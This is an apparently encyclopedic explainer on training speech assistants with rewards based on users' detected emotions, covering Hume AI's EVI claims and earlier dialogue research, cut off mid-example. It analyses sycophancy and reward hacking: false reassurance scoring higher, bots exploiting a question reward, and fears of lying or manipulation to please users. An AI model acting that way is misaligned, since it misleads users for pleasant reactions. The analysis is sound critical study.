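# Using a speech assistant's effect on its user's tone of voice as a training reward

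## What does it mean to reward an assistant for how its user sounds?

A speech assistant is a program that people talk to and that answers aloud. Some assistants not only transcribe the user's words but also estimate how the user feels from prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality of speech. Developers can use this estimate to choose a fitting tone for the next reply or to grade the last one. If the user sounds happier or calmer after an answer, training can make similar answers more common, in which case the user has graded the answer without intending to.

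Suppose a tenant, speaking quickly in a tight, high voice, tells the assistant on her phone that she has texted her landlord to say she is moving out. She asks whether that counts as notice. The assistant gently replies that many leases require a signed letter and that she should check hers tonight. She breathes out and says flatly, "Oh. Okay."

The system receives her question as audio. One component transcribes it. Another performs vocal emotion recognition, estimating which emotions a speaker's voice expresses, and attaches scores to the sentence, such as 0.6 for anxiety and 0.1 for calmness. Some systems instead rate the voice on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). Either way, the scores describe expressed emotion, meaning what the voice conveys to listeners, which may differ from what the tenant feels. A language model then writes the reply and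 a synthetic voice speaks it. Hume's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, the documentation for a voice interface that Hume AI will withdraw on 13 November 2026, describes much the same arrangement. Each user message carries a transcript and measures of vocal expression, and the synthetic voice responds to frustration with an apologetic tone and to sadness with sympathy.

The tenant's "Oh. Okay." then goes through the same steps and gets its own scores, perhaps high on disappointment and low on calm. Those scores can influence the assistant's next reply, and they are also some evidence about its previous one. To use them as evidence, a developer only has to log them with the previous reply, since the existing microphone and detector already produce them.

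### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to change an assistant's behaviour using such numbers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an update to ChatGPT, describes the process. Trainers give the model a prompt and have it write responses. They rate the responses, then update the model to make higher-rated ones more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward, the number that training is meant to increase.

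Training with this reward changes the assistant's policy, which is its rule for choosing replies. *Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the policy as a function that takes the conversation so far and returns a response with its probability. Changing a shared policy alters the odds of each reply for everyone who later asks a similar question, whereas an assistant could personalise its replies by storing a note that this tenant takes bad news hard, without affecting anyone else.

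There is a practical difficulty, which is that the tenant reacted to one reply. Training has to compare many candidate replies, most of which no user will ever hear. Developers therefore often build a reward model, a second model that predicts the reward a reply would receive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, set out the standard two stages: fit the reward model to users' preferences, then adjust the policy to raise the predicted reward. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

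E[ r̂(x, y) ], with the reply y drawn from π,

where x is the conversation so far and r̂ is the reward model's prediction. Trainers often add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. If the data behind r̂ are recordings of how people sounded after each reply, then r̂ predicts how people will sound, and the policy moves toward replies after which they sound good.

### Three uses of one emotion score

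A developer can use a detected emotion as an input, a statistic or a reward, and product descriptions do not always make clear which.

When the emotion score is used as an input, the tenant's anxious voice affects only the assistant's next reply. In *Sympatheia* (2026), a research voice assistant, valence and arousal steer the spoken response. These values may come from the user's speech or, where the voice is neutral or ambiguous, from an external sensor or a control that the user sets. The assistant uses emotion as information about the situation, like the time of day, and isn't rewarded if the user cheers up.

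When the score is used as a statistic, people read it, but it doesn't change the model by itself. For example, a team might chart how calm users sound after replies about billing, notice a drop one Tuesday and find a bug.

As a reward, the score changes the model. A user-emotion reward is a reward computed from the emotion detected in the user after the assistant's reply. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, tried the input and the reward in turn on a bus-information service, which makes the difference easy to see. In their input experiment the system received a label for the caller's sentiment and learned to give irritated callers a more detailed prompt, with an example of what to say. Training did change that model, but its target was the system action recorded in old call logs; the caller's later mood earned it nothing. In the reward experiment, mood entered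 the target itself. For turns where the caller showed some sentiment, the reward was

−5·P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10·P(positive),

where each P is the detector's probability. A turn that the detector rates 70% negative, 25% neutral and 5% positive earns −3.25, and one rated 10%, 60% and 30% earns +1.9. Finding the caller a bus still earned 20 points and failing to do so cost 10, so emotion was one term among several. The experiment also stopped short of rewarding a tone of voice: the callers were simulated, and their sentiment came from signs such as interruptions and repetitions, with no acoustic measurements.

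The statistic can influence how the assistant behaves once someone uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains five candidate assistants, measures how calm users sound with each, and ships the one with the best score. The team has then selected for an effect on users' emotions, even though no reward function includes emotion. The pressure is weaker than in reinforcement learning because the team can only pick among five finished candidates, while reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over a very large number of replies. It can still build up if each release starts from the last winner.

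OpenAI's account of its ChatGPT update shows a company using statistics about users' reactions to decide whether to launch a model. The company tested the candidate with a small group of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' signals were positive. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered people and validated their doubts. The case does not isolate the effect of selecting a model this way, since the same update had also used thumbs ratings as a reward during training.

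### Feedback that users give without meaning to

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback because the user stops and knowingly rates the response. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1–3% of users are willing to do this, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

Companies also pay raters to score or compare replies, and can collect as many judgements as the budget allows. The raters know what their judgements are for, and the answer usually doesn't affect them, whereas the tenant asked about her own lease. Raters can also take their time. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to search the internet when judging a small language model's answers, because its errors were hard to spot at first glance. The tenant says "Oh. Okay." a second after the reply, before she has opened the lease.

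Implicit feedback is evidence about a reply that comes from the user's behaviour rather than from a rating the user chose to give. It is common in text chat. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user turns. Praise was rare, and most of the feedback was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something that was missing.

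These reactions can be useful as well as common. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's next message. On real conversations, seeing the feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. These figures are approximate, because an automatic judge decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because a user who writes that a chart's vertical axis has no label has told the model what to fix.

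Tone of voice carries much less information than that. A flat "okay" may mean that the answer was poor, that the answer was good and the news was bad, or that the tenant has had a long day. In this respect tone is closer to what Chang and colleagues measured, which was the mouse movements and gaze of crowd workers reading replies from language models. They trained a model to predict which of two replies each worker preferred. It was right about 55% of the time with text alone, where guessing would give 50%, and 64% of the time with the recorded movements. So behaviour that people hardly control can help predict what they like, though in this experiment it didn't help a great deal.

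Even if the signal works, users may not know that it is being used. The workers in that experiment had consented to the recording, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people who have not consented. With a speech assistant, it is harder to tell what the user has consented to. The tenant knows that the service receives her voice, and she may know that it analyses her mood so that it can answer kindly, but she may not know that her sigh will affect what the assistant tells the next tenant.

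Implicit signals also have gaps, and the gaps in voice differ from those in clicks. Wang and colleagues write the observed signal as Y = Y*·T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply and T is 1 if the user acted on it, for instance by copying the text. They stress that inaction doesn't imply dislike, since a satisfied reader who copies nothing leaves the same record as a dissatisfied one. A speaking user leaves a record on nearly every turn, because every utterance has some prosody, but the detector returns a score whether or not the reply affected the user's voice. The assistant's last reply gets no score when, for example, a tenant gets what she needs and hangs up without speaking again.

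### The user's reaction and the assistant's manner

Much of the research on "empathetic" speech systems instead uses an emotion-match reward, which rewards the assistant for speaking in a tone judged to suit the user's, regardless of how the user then reacts. Call the emotion in the tenant's question e₀, the emotion in the assistant's voice v, and the emotion in the tenant's next utterance e₁. An emotion-match reward depends on e₀ and v, so the system could compute it before she speaks again, whereas a user-emotion reward depends on e₁.

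*EchoChat* (2026) belongs to the matching kind. Its reward model takes the user's audio, the inferred emotional state and the spoken reply. It scores the content from 0 to 5 and gives a 0 or 1 for whether the voice fits the user's state. *ParaS2S* (2025) trains a speech model with a similar automatic judge, which takes into account sarcasm and the speaker's age and gender as well as emotion. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) compares the emotion in each candidate reply with the emotion in a recording of a human speaker, and trains the system to prefer the closest candidate over the most distant.

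In that last design, the two candidates must contain identical words. The preference can teach the assistant to sound warmer when it tells the tenant to check her lease, but it gives the assistant no direct reason to tell her anything else. Not every matching reward has this protection. The content score in *EchoChat* covers whether a reply is supportive, appropriate and coherent, so it can affect the words too.

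Two 2025 papers base the reward on the user's emotion. *RLVER* uses a simulated user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, as the training reward. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* converts a simulated user's next emotion to +1, 0 or −1 and compares the result across alternative replies to the same message. The word "feedback" in a paper's title does not show which kind of reward it uses. Zhang and colleagues train with two chatbots talking to each other and reward the sentiment in the bot's own candidate sentence, although they speak of implicit feedback.

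The distinction matters most when the pleasant answer is wrong. Suppose the assistant had told the tenant, in the same gentle voice, "Yes, a text is fine, you can relax," and she had laughed and thanked it. If her lease requires a letter, that reply was sycophantic. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when that makes the answer less accurate or useful. It need not be cheerful, and OpenAI also counted fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the faults of its withdrawn update. It can also happen without the user arguing for an answer. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tests audio language models for sycophancy with scripted pressure, such as a user who asks "Are you sure?", but the tenant only sounded worried.

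A reward for matching the user's tone could score a true reply and a falsely reassuring one equally. A reward for the user's relief favours the false reply, and comparing alternative replies, as *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis* does, would not help because the false reply would still score higher. *Bimodal Speech Emotion Recognition Using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2019) suggests a different baseline, the emotion that a message of that kind would be expected to provoke. With that baseline, an assistant that delivers bad news is not penalised when the user sounds as disappointed as expected.

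## What did Hume AI say its voice interface was optimised for?

In 2024 Hume AI told customers that its speech assistant, the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), learned from users' reactions and optimised for their happiness, which amounts to a reward based on users' emotions. Alan Cowen, a psychologist who had earlier led a Google team working on computers and emotion, founded the company in 2021, according to a profile by the investment researchers Contrary Research. Hume launched EVI in March 2024 but published little about how it learned from users' reactions, and later descriptions of its training do not match the early ones.

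### How EVI handled a user's voice

EVI transcribed what the user said, and Hume attached expression measures to each sentence of the transcript. A reporter for the American radio programme Marketplace tried EVI for *A tour of “emotionally intelligent” AI*. After each request, the screen listed the expressions EVI had purportedly detected, from a set of 48 that included awkwardness and contempt.

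Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* describes each score as the model's confidence that human listeners would hear a given emotion, so the tenant's 0.6 for anxiety does not measure how anxious she was. The scores are based on her wording as well as her tone, and are steadier for whole sentences than for single words.

The scores then went to what Hume called a speech-language model, a language model that took in both the words and the scores, wrote a reply and guided how the synthetic voice spoke it. This model produced the apologetic tone for frustration and the sympathetic tone for sadness. EVI also used the user's tone to judge when she had finished talking. These features use emotion as an input and don't require a reward.

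Developers could have an outside language model, from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, choose the words EVI spoke. EVI then converted its expression scores into text, sent them to the outside model with the transcript, and spoke the reply. The FAQ compares EVI in this role to an actor performing someone else's script. EVI 4-mini, the newest version in the documentation, required an outside model.

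This limits what Hume could have changed with such a reward. If Anthropic's model tells the tenant to check her lease, Hume can train the voice that speaks the advice but cannot retrain the model that wrote it. However, EVI 3 could write its own answers, and in the 2024 version Hume's model always produced the first response, even when another model supplied the longer one. In those versions, rewarding Hume's model when users sounded happy could have affected what the assistant told people.

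### The claims, from 2024 to 2026

Hume AI's *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* (2024) says, under the feature heading "Aligned with your application", that EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Three weeks later, Hume AI's *Introducing Hume’s Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API* (2024) changed the heading to "Aligned with well-being". It said that Hume had trained EVI on human reactions "to optimize for positive expressions like happiness and satisfaction", and that EVI continuously learned from users' reactions.

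The two headings describe different goals. A subscription company may want its application to keep callers from cancelling, even if cancelling would be better for them. The April text also states the target more exactly, since a microphone can pick up a positive expression but not happiness itself.

A product page from the period of EVI 2, Hume AI's *The empathic conversational AI toolkit*, says that Hume optimised EVI for user satisfaction through "reinforcement learning for human expression". The method is unclear because "for" could mean only that Hume trained the assistant to speak more expressively, whereas reinforcement learning *from* human expression would take the reward from how people sound. Contrary Research writes "from", but describes the technique as honing the model's output toward the preferred qualities of a human voice, which is closer to training for expressive speech.

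Hume's stated target for the next version, released in May 2025, was the voice. Cowen wrote in *Introducing EVI 3* that Hume had used reinforcement learning to "identify and hone the preferred qualities of any human voice". He did not explain whose preferences these were or how Hume had collected them. By autumn 2026, Hume's documentation still included most of the April 2024 feature list, nearly word for word, but not the item about well-being and users' reactions.

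### What Hume disclosed about training

Some of the conflict between these accounts disappears once we separate the model that detects emotion from the model that produces replies.

The detector's training is the better documented of the two. Cowen described it at length in *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, an interview recorded in December 2023 for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Hume ran surveys in which hundreds of thousands of people reacted to material, acted out expressions or talked with one another. They reported their own experiences and judged what others were expressing. Hume assigned the tasks at random so that the model would not, for example, associate an expression with women because women appeared more often in a certain setting. Marketplace also lists podcasts and other media as training material. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice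 Firm Hume AI* (2026), which draws on a report in Wired, mentions experts who annotated emotional cues in real conversations. A detector could have learned from all of these sources, but none involves rewarding an assistant for its effect on a user.

Cowen described two stages for the model that produces replies. Hume took existing language models, such as Mistral and Llama 2, and trained them further on video of people talking. It turned the measured expressions into new tokens, the units in which a language model reads text, and placed them among the words. Cowen said that after tens of billions of tokens, the model had learned how expressions affect what people say next and how words affect the expressions that follow. A model that can predict how a listener will sound after a given sentence does most of what the reward model r̂ described earlier needs to do.

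The other stage was reinforcement learning. Cowen said that Hume could use people's reactions in video as reinforcement, so that the model would produce language that made people happier, or answers that left them satisfied rather than frustrated. He said Hume could do this over days if customers used a product for long enough. He was mostly describing what was possible, but at one point he said that Hume was already training models to produce words that "evoke the right set of reactions". EVI had not yet launched, so those reactions may not have come from people talking to it.

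Other remarks point to more ordinary methods. In the same interview Cowen mentioned a survey in which people talked to a prototype and then reported whether the experience was good, which is an explicit rating. A Hume product manager told the software developer Nicole Tietz in 2024 that EVI's tone came from predictions of how a human would sound when saying something similar. This is a form of imitation and doesn't require a reward. Cowen also told Marketplace that the assistant "learns from you over time", but he was talking about personalisation, which need not involve training.

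The public record supports the claim that Hume trained its detectors on self-reports and listeners' judgements. The evidence that it optimised for preferred voice qualities is a single sentence. The evidence that it optimised for users' reactions consists of marketing claims and Cowen's interview. No public technical report shows that Hume used the tone of live EVI users as a reward, and its announcements and documentation don't give a reward formula, the number of conversations used or a comparison of EVI before and after such training. Hume may have done this without publishing the details, or its marketing may have overstated what it had built.

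Hume evaluated EVI 3 by asking participants to rate it against OpenAI's GPT-4o. They talked with each for one to three minutes, without knowing which was which, and tried to get the AI to say something interesting. They then rated each on amusement, audio quality, empathy, expressiveness, interruption handling, naturalness and response speed. EVI 3 scored higher on all seven, none of which covers whether an answer was correct or useful. Hume also had the tools to measure whether participants sounded happier with EVI 3, but Cowen's post does not report that comparison.

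Hume's customers could have built the reward themselves. Hume AI's developer guidance suggests applying statistics or machine learning to expression data to improve an application. In the podcast, Cowen gave the example of a company that has a manager listen to 100 or 200 support calls and mark how well each one went. Hume fits a model that predicts the manager's marks from the caller's words and expressions. The company then runs this model on its unlabelled calls and trains an automated agent on the results. Hume AI reports in *Emotional intelligence for any application* that adding the voice cut errors in classifying Lawyer.com's calls by a factor of 2.8 compared with using words alone.

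This design is safer than rewarding happiness directly, because it uses tone only as evidence of the manager's opinion. A manager who hears an agent cheer up a caller with a false promise can mark the call as bad. This safeguard works only if she notices the false promise and the fitted model learns to distinguish such calls from good ones using a few hundred examples.

### Cowen's argument for learning from expression

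In the launch announcement, Cowen wrote that "superficial human ratings and instructions" guided current AI systems and were prone to error. He argued in the podcast that learning from people's reactions scales, unlike reinforcement learning from human ratings.

Companies already have plenty of data on engagement, meaning how long or how often people use a product, but Hume and its backers thought it was a bad target. In *Hume AI* (2023), written when it led an investment round in the company, Union Square Ventures asked whether developers could optimise algorithms for happiness and satisfaction instead of engagement, which drives many applications. Usage figures don't show whether a person keeps scrolling because she is enjoying herself, because she is angry or because she can't stop.

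Cowen thinks expression is closer to what matters than purchases are. He defines happiness as experiencing positive emotions in the moment, and well-being as happiness combined with how people reflect on it, which psychologists call satisfaction with life. If he is right, a delighted voice is direct evidence about part of well-being, whereas a purchase reflects something that may or may not accompany it. He did not want to maximise a single pleasant feeling. He said people value a mixture that includes love, awe and surprise, which endless cute cat videos would not provide.

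Cowen also wanted to measure the effects over long periods. Suppose a user asks an AI system to make her bank balance as large as possible by next week. Cowen thought the system should predict how each way of doing this would affect her well-being, and other people's, over the following week, month and year, and should put well-being ahead of the instruction when the two conflict. He called this the solution to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

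In this form, the argument addresses false reassurance. An assistant that tells the tenant her text message counts as notice relieves her tonight. But if her landlord then charges her another month's rent, a reward that covers the whole period should favour an assistant that told her to check the lease.

Cowen acknowledged that testing such a system properly would take years of observing the same people. He proposed training on existing recordings instead, from which a model could learn what he called emotional affordances, the opportunities a situation offers to make someone feel better or worse. The system would then keep learning after release. But a recording of a conversation mostly shows how someone reacted within seconds or minutes. The assistant on the tenant's phone can pick up the relief in her voice, but it probably isn't listening when the landlord calls. Cowen's argument therefore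 supports a long-run reward, but Hume never showed it could compute one, and the reward that was easy to compute was short-run.

Cowen called customer satisfaction scores noisy because a customer may be unhappy about something outside the company's control, or may be "just a jerk". Partly for this reason, he preferred a manager's judgement of the call. Tone of voice has the same fault, because an unreasonable customer also sounds unhappy.

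### Tietz's objection

Nicole Tietz's *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* (May 2024) argues that if Hume trained EVI to optimise for positive expressions, as it claimed in April, then it trained EVI to produce "positive expressions, not good outcomes". A language model trained that way may lie or manipulate to get those expressions, and one with an expressive voice can use its tone to do so.

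She inferred this from one sentence of marketing. She had not caught EVI lying to please her, and she said she could not find out how Hume had trained the models. If the sentence doesn't describe EVI accurately, her objection doesn't apply to it, though it still applies to any system that fits the description.

Tietz was not hostile to the technology. She described a customer meeting that she thought had gone well because the customer said positive things. Her boss thought it had gone badly, having noticed displeasure that the customer never stated. A tool that could detect this would have helped her, and the story supports Cowen's view that tone carries information that words leave out. But her boss had used the customer's displeasure to learn that something was wrong. A system rewarded when the customer sounds pleased could fix the problem, or it could find an easier way to change how the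 customer sounds.

The two differ less about goals than it may seem, because Cowen also wanted good outcomes. He treated expression as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. They disagree about whether training heavily on the proxy would still produce those outcomes, and neither had data on that.

### Whether Hume's principles forbid the reward

Hume set up a nonprofit, the Hume Initiative, to write ethical guidelines for this kind of technology. The nonprofit's *Guiding Principles* cover six topics, two of which are relevant to the reward.

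Under the principle of emotional primacy, developers should treat human emotion as an end in itself, not as a means. The Initiative warns that an AI system can learn to exploit people's emotions if it takes in their emotional behaviour and optimises for a third party's objective, such as purchases, engagement or habit formation. It says developers should base any decision to increase or decrease laughter or anger on measures of users' well-being.

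Those measures, as described under the principle of beneficence, include people's own reports of their emotions and life satisfaction. They also include what the Initiative calls objective proxies, such as health outcomes, achieving goals and emotional expression.

Read literally, these principles allow a reward for happy-sounding users. Such a reward has no third-party objective, laughter is an end in itself, and expression is on the list of acceptable measures. But using expression as both the reward and the measure of well-being is circular. If a developer rewards an assistant when users laugh, then cites more laughter as evidence that well-being has risen, it has shown only that the training worked. To learn whether users are better off, the developer has to look at something outside the reward, such as users' own reports a month later or whether they got what they came for.

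A stricter reading would require this. The Initiative asks for replicable studies of a system's behaviour over time, and it regards the people affected as the best judges of whether a technology serves their well-being. It publishes separate advice on measuring well-being. A developer who looked only at users' voices would fall short of these standards. But none of the six principles requires an assistant to tell the truth, so a developer applying them would detect a false reassurance only if it later led to visible harm.

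The ban on third-party objectives is also hard to apply to a training run, because it depends on the developer's purpose. The principle would forbid an insurer from rewarding its phone assistant for calming callers so that they make fewer complaints, but it would permit a charity to train the same assistant with the same reward for its callers' sake.

Rewarding an assistant for its user's enjoyment may still lead it to increase engagement. Ben Bland, who helped develop ethical standards for empathic AI at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, told Marketplace that a player could become addicted to a computer game that adjusts itself according to how much the player seems to be enjoying it.

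A product manager told Tietz that Hume vetted every application customers built on its software for compliance with Hume's values. Hume did not publish a comparable review of how it trained EVI, although under the Initiative's transparency principle, people who share their data should be able to see how a system processes it and for what purpose.

### Hume after Cowen

On 22 January 2026 Hume AI (2026) announced that Cowen had joined Google, which would also take a non-exclusive licence to some of Hume's technology. eWeek reported that he and several of Hume's engineers were going to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Hume's new chief executive, Andrew Ettinger, had been chief revenue officer at Appen, which supplies AI laboratories with datasets and evaluation software.

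Hume was moving into a similar business, selling voice data, annotation, evaluation and training tools to other AI developers, and expected more than $100 million in revenue from it that year. The tools included a reinforcement-learning "voice gym" for making voice models more realistic and expressive.

In July, Ettinger described the new approach to rewards in Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt*. He argued that the reward should reflect whether people listening to each turn think the delivery suited the moment and the reply acknowledged what the user's voice had conveyed. Diverse human raters would supply the labels. This emotion-match reward relies on the human ratings that Cowen had dismissed as superficial two years earlier, although Hume had always used listeners' judgements to help train its detectors.

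The article addresses the problem Tietz had raised, without mentioning her. Ettinger wrote that the emotional reward must be separable from the reward for completing the task, so that a model can't earn a high score for warmth by abandoning the task. Keeping two scores is not enough to prevent this. Suppose an honest reply gets 4 for the task and 1 for warmth, while a soothing but useless one gets 1 and 5. The useless reply wins by 6 to 5 if the trainer adds the scores, but the honest reply wins if the trainer first rejects any reply that scores below 3 on the task. The article does not explain how Hume combines the two scores.

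Hume's later products continued the move toward measurement. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* presents a benchmark for voice systems and offers the same infrastructure to laboratories that want preference data for reinforcement learning. Plushcap's *Hume Blog*, an index of the company's posts, dates new interfaces for measuring expression to October 2026 and an Audio Decision API to November. Other developers can therefore still buy the scores that a user-emotion reward would need.

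In January Hume had promised a new speech-to-speech model within weeks, but by the autumn it had posted a notice in its documentation that access to EVI and to its text-to-speech service would end at 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, and that it would then permanently delete the data in customers' accounts. Plushcap's index has only one entry for November, which is about the Audio Decision API, so whether the shutdown took place on that date is unconfirmed.

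## How have dialogue systems been trained on users' emotional reactions?

Hume never published a reward formula, but other researchers have published several since the early 2010s. Their users were either simulated or typed their messages, so none of this work rewarded an assistant for how a real person's voice sounded. The results depended partly on how much freedom the system had. Systems that chose from a short list of actions became somewhat better at their tasks, while those that wrote their own sentences could also learn to be cheerful, which did not always make them more useful.

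### Simulated moods and short lists of actions

Early systems had a dialogue manager, a component that chose the next action, such as asking for a detail or confirming it. Training one took many conversations, because most of the reward came at the end and depended on whether the user got what she wanted. Around 2013, Ferreira and Lefèvre tried to speed up training by adding a reward for social signals such as smiles and nods (*On the use of social signal for reward shaping in reinforcement learning*). Their test system gave tourist information about an imaginary town. It lost 1 point for every turn and gained 20 if the user reached her goal.

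They placed the user's apparent mood, ψ, on a five-point scale from −1 to 1. The extra reward for a turn was

0.95·ψ(after) − ψ(before),

which they multiplied by a weight of 4. If the mood rises from 0.5 to 1, the turn earns 0.45 before weighting and 1.8 after it. If the mood simply stays at 1, the turn earns slightly less than nothing. The term therefore pays for improvement, and a term of this form does not change which policy is best.

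The experiment used a simulated user, with no camera or microphone. The user had a list of things to tell and ask the system, and the researchers calculated the user's mood from progress through that list. Confirming a detail counted as a good sign, while correcting the system or repeating something counted as a bad one.

With the extra reward, the system needed about 100 dialogues to reach a level that otherwise took 200. Its final performance was also better, by the equivalent of about half a turn. Using only bad signs worked better than using only good signs, which did slightly worse than no social reward. These differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

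Ferreira and Lefèvre then reversed some of the signals to imitate a faulty detector. In a test that also included other errors, the system completed 91.1% of dialogues without the social reward and 93.4% with perfect signals. The figure fell to 91.7% when 30% of the signals were wrong and to 89.3% when half were. So a mood detector could be wrong fairly often and still help, if its mistakes were random.

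A detector used on real people's voices would also make systematic mistakes, as one of the sample dialogues suggests. The user wants a bar that serves beer in the east of town. The system says there isn't one and suggests a bar near the castle, which the user accepts with some resignation. The simulator gives the user's mood the highest score because the conversation has moved forward. A real person might sound as flat as the tenant did, and a reward based on the voice would then penalize a correct answer.

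Shi and Yu came closer to using real emotion in their bus-information service. They labelled 517 turns from recorded calls and trained an emotion detector on the sound of the caller's voice, the words, and events such as interruptions. They measured the detector by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. It scored 0.64 with sound alone, 0.66 with words alone and 0.69 with all three. Leaving out the sound lowered the score only from 0.69 to 0.67.

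Only 10 of the 517 turns in calls to the automated bus line were positive. The reward formula gave up to 10 points for a positive caller, but in practice it must have mainly penalized the system for annoying people.

Shi and Yu used a simulated caller for the reinforcement learning, and took its interruptions and repetitions from a real caller at a similar point in a recorded call. In one sample dialogue, the system asks the caller for his destination just after he has given it. The ordinary reward subtracts 1 point, as it does for any extra turn, but the sentiment reward subtracts 4.01.

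The last reply in that dialogue tells the caller that no bus matches his request, and it still earns the full 20 points for success. The formula counts sentiment only in the turns before the last one, so the caller's disappointment at this news doesn't lower the reward. If sentiment counted on every turn, the system could lose points for an honest final answer.

The best version of the sentiment reward raised the success rate from 92.4% to 94.3% and shortened the calls. It also sped up learning. After about 5,000 rounds of training, the system succeeded 60% of the time with the sentiment reward and 55% with the ordinary one.

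It is unclear how much of this came from reading the caller's mood correctly. Only 36% of turns had a matching moment in the recordings. The simplest version of the reward gave the unmatched turns the sentiment of a random caller, and the system still reached a 93.8% success rate. Most of the sampled callers were neutral or annoyed, so the reward may have helped partly by penalizing long calls. Other versions replaced the random callers with a fixed penalty for repeated questions. Doubling that penalty from 2.5 to 5 made little difference, but raising it to 10 lowered the success rate sharply. Shi and Yu attributed this drop to the system learning too much from repetitions and too little from the real callers' sentiment.

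### Chatbots that write their own sentences

A bus system with five possible actions has few ways to charm anyone. A chatbot that can write any sentence has many more.

Zhang and colleagues, who trained two chatbots by having them talk to each other, scored each candidate sentence on three things. These were whether its stance was positive or negative, how positive its sentiment was on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely it was to bring the conversation to a halt. They gave the three scores weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, then averaged the result with an older reward for avoiding dull, repetitive or incoherent sentences. The sentiment part was

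f(a)·[log p(a | s) + log p′(u | a)],

where f(a) is the sentiment of sentence a, s is the recent conversation and u is the previous utterance. The bracket measures how well the sentence fits what came before it.

Taken literally, this formula lowers the reward as the sentiment score rises, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. But the trained bots produced cheerful lines such as "You're the best!" and "I'll be good to you", so the actual code probably used a different sign or scale.

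Three judges then held 25 conversations with each of two bots, one trained with the new reward and one with only the older reward. Their average satisfaction was 2.30 out of 4 with the new reward and 1.97 without it, and their conversations lasted 11.5 turns instead of 8.8. The rules allowed only small talk, not factual questions, so the judges could not tell whether the new reward made the bot's factual answers worse.

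No human reaction entered that training. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, did use the reactions of real people, although these people were typing. The researchers put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They then went back through the logs and calculated several rewards:

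- the sentiment of the user's messages, and any change from negative to positive;
- the length of the conversation and the number of words the user typed;
- laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha";
- how close the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message;
- whether the bot asked a question.

The total reward was a weighted combination of these. The last was the only one a bot could earn without a response from the user, and the researchers recognised that a bot could easily exploit it.

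Learning from old logs has a particular danger. The new bot cannot try out a reply and see how people react, so training can give a high value to strange replies that nobody has ever tested. To limit this, Jaques and colleagues maximised

E[r]/c − KL(q ‖ p),

where r is the reward and c is a constant that controls how much it counts. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy q has moved from the original language model p.

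Without this penalty, a bot learned to ask a question on every turn and fill every reply to the maximum length, and much of what it wrote was nonsense. Bots trained with the penalty stayed fluent and became more polite, supportive and cheerful. The researchers thought this was because cheerful replies had drawn positive responses in the logs.

In one sample chat, the bot apologises for no clear reason. The user tells it not to be sorry and that it did a good job. A sentiment reward would count this as a success, although the bot had only apologised.

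Jaques and colleagues also trained separate bots, each on a single reward, and had crowd workers rate them on five qualities, for a maximum total of 35. The bot trained on users' sentiment scored highest, at 15.4. The bots trained on laughter and on users' up and down votes each scored about 13. Users seldom voted and hardly ever typed a laugh, so those two bots had little to learn from. The researchers concluded that implicit signals are a more scalable source of training data than votes. However, the scores had margins of error of about 1.5 points or more, so the bots' ranking is uncertain.

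Comparing the trained bots with the original language model is more informative about the reward itself. The trained bots drew more positive reactions from people than the original did, but people did not give them higher quality ratings. The researchers attributed this to rewards that did not fully capture what makes a conversation good.

### How a system can ignore emotions that have nothing to do with it

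A user may sound happy because of the assistant's reply or because her friend has just walked in. *NARLE* (Zhou, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that tries to tell such cases apart for an email assistant. The assistant schedules meetings and has to work out what the sender of each email wants. Human labellers were barred from reading much of the customers' email, so the researchers wanted the assistant to learn from users' reactions instead.

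Suppose the tenant emails Sam, her letting agent, asking to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, and copies in the assistant. One round of training then works as follows.

1. A filter called ScopeIt removes the sentences that have nothing to do with scheduling.
2. A small language model gives a probability to each possible intent, for example 0.5 for changing a meeting, 0.3 for cancelling one and 0.2 for anything else. The assistant picks an intent at random according to these probabilities. This time it picks "cancel".
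3. The assistant cancels the meeting and tells everyone.
4. The tenant replies, "Congratulations on the baby, Sam! I wanted Friday, not a cancellation. How annoying." A modified version of ScopeIt looks for sentences that express emotion about the assistant's task, so it drops the congratulations and keeps the complaint.
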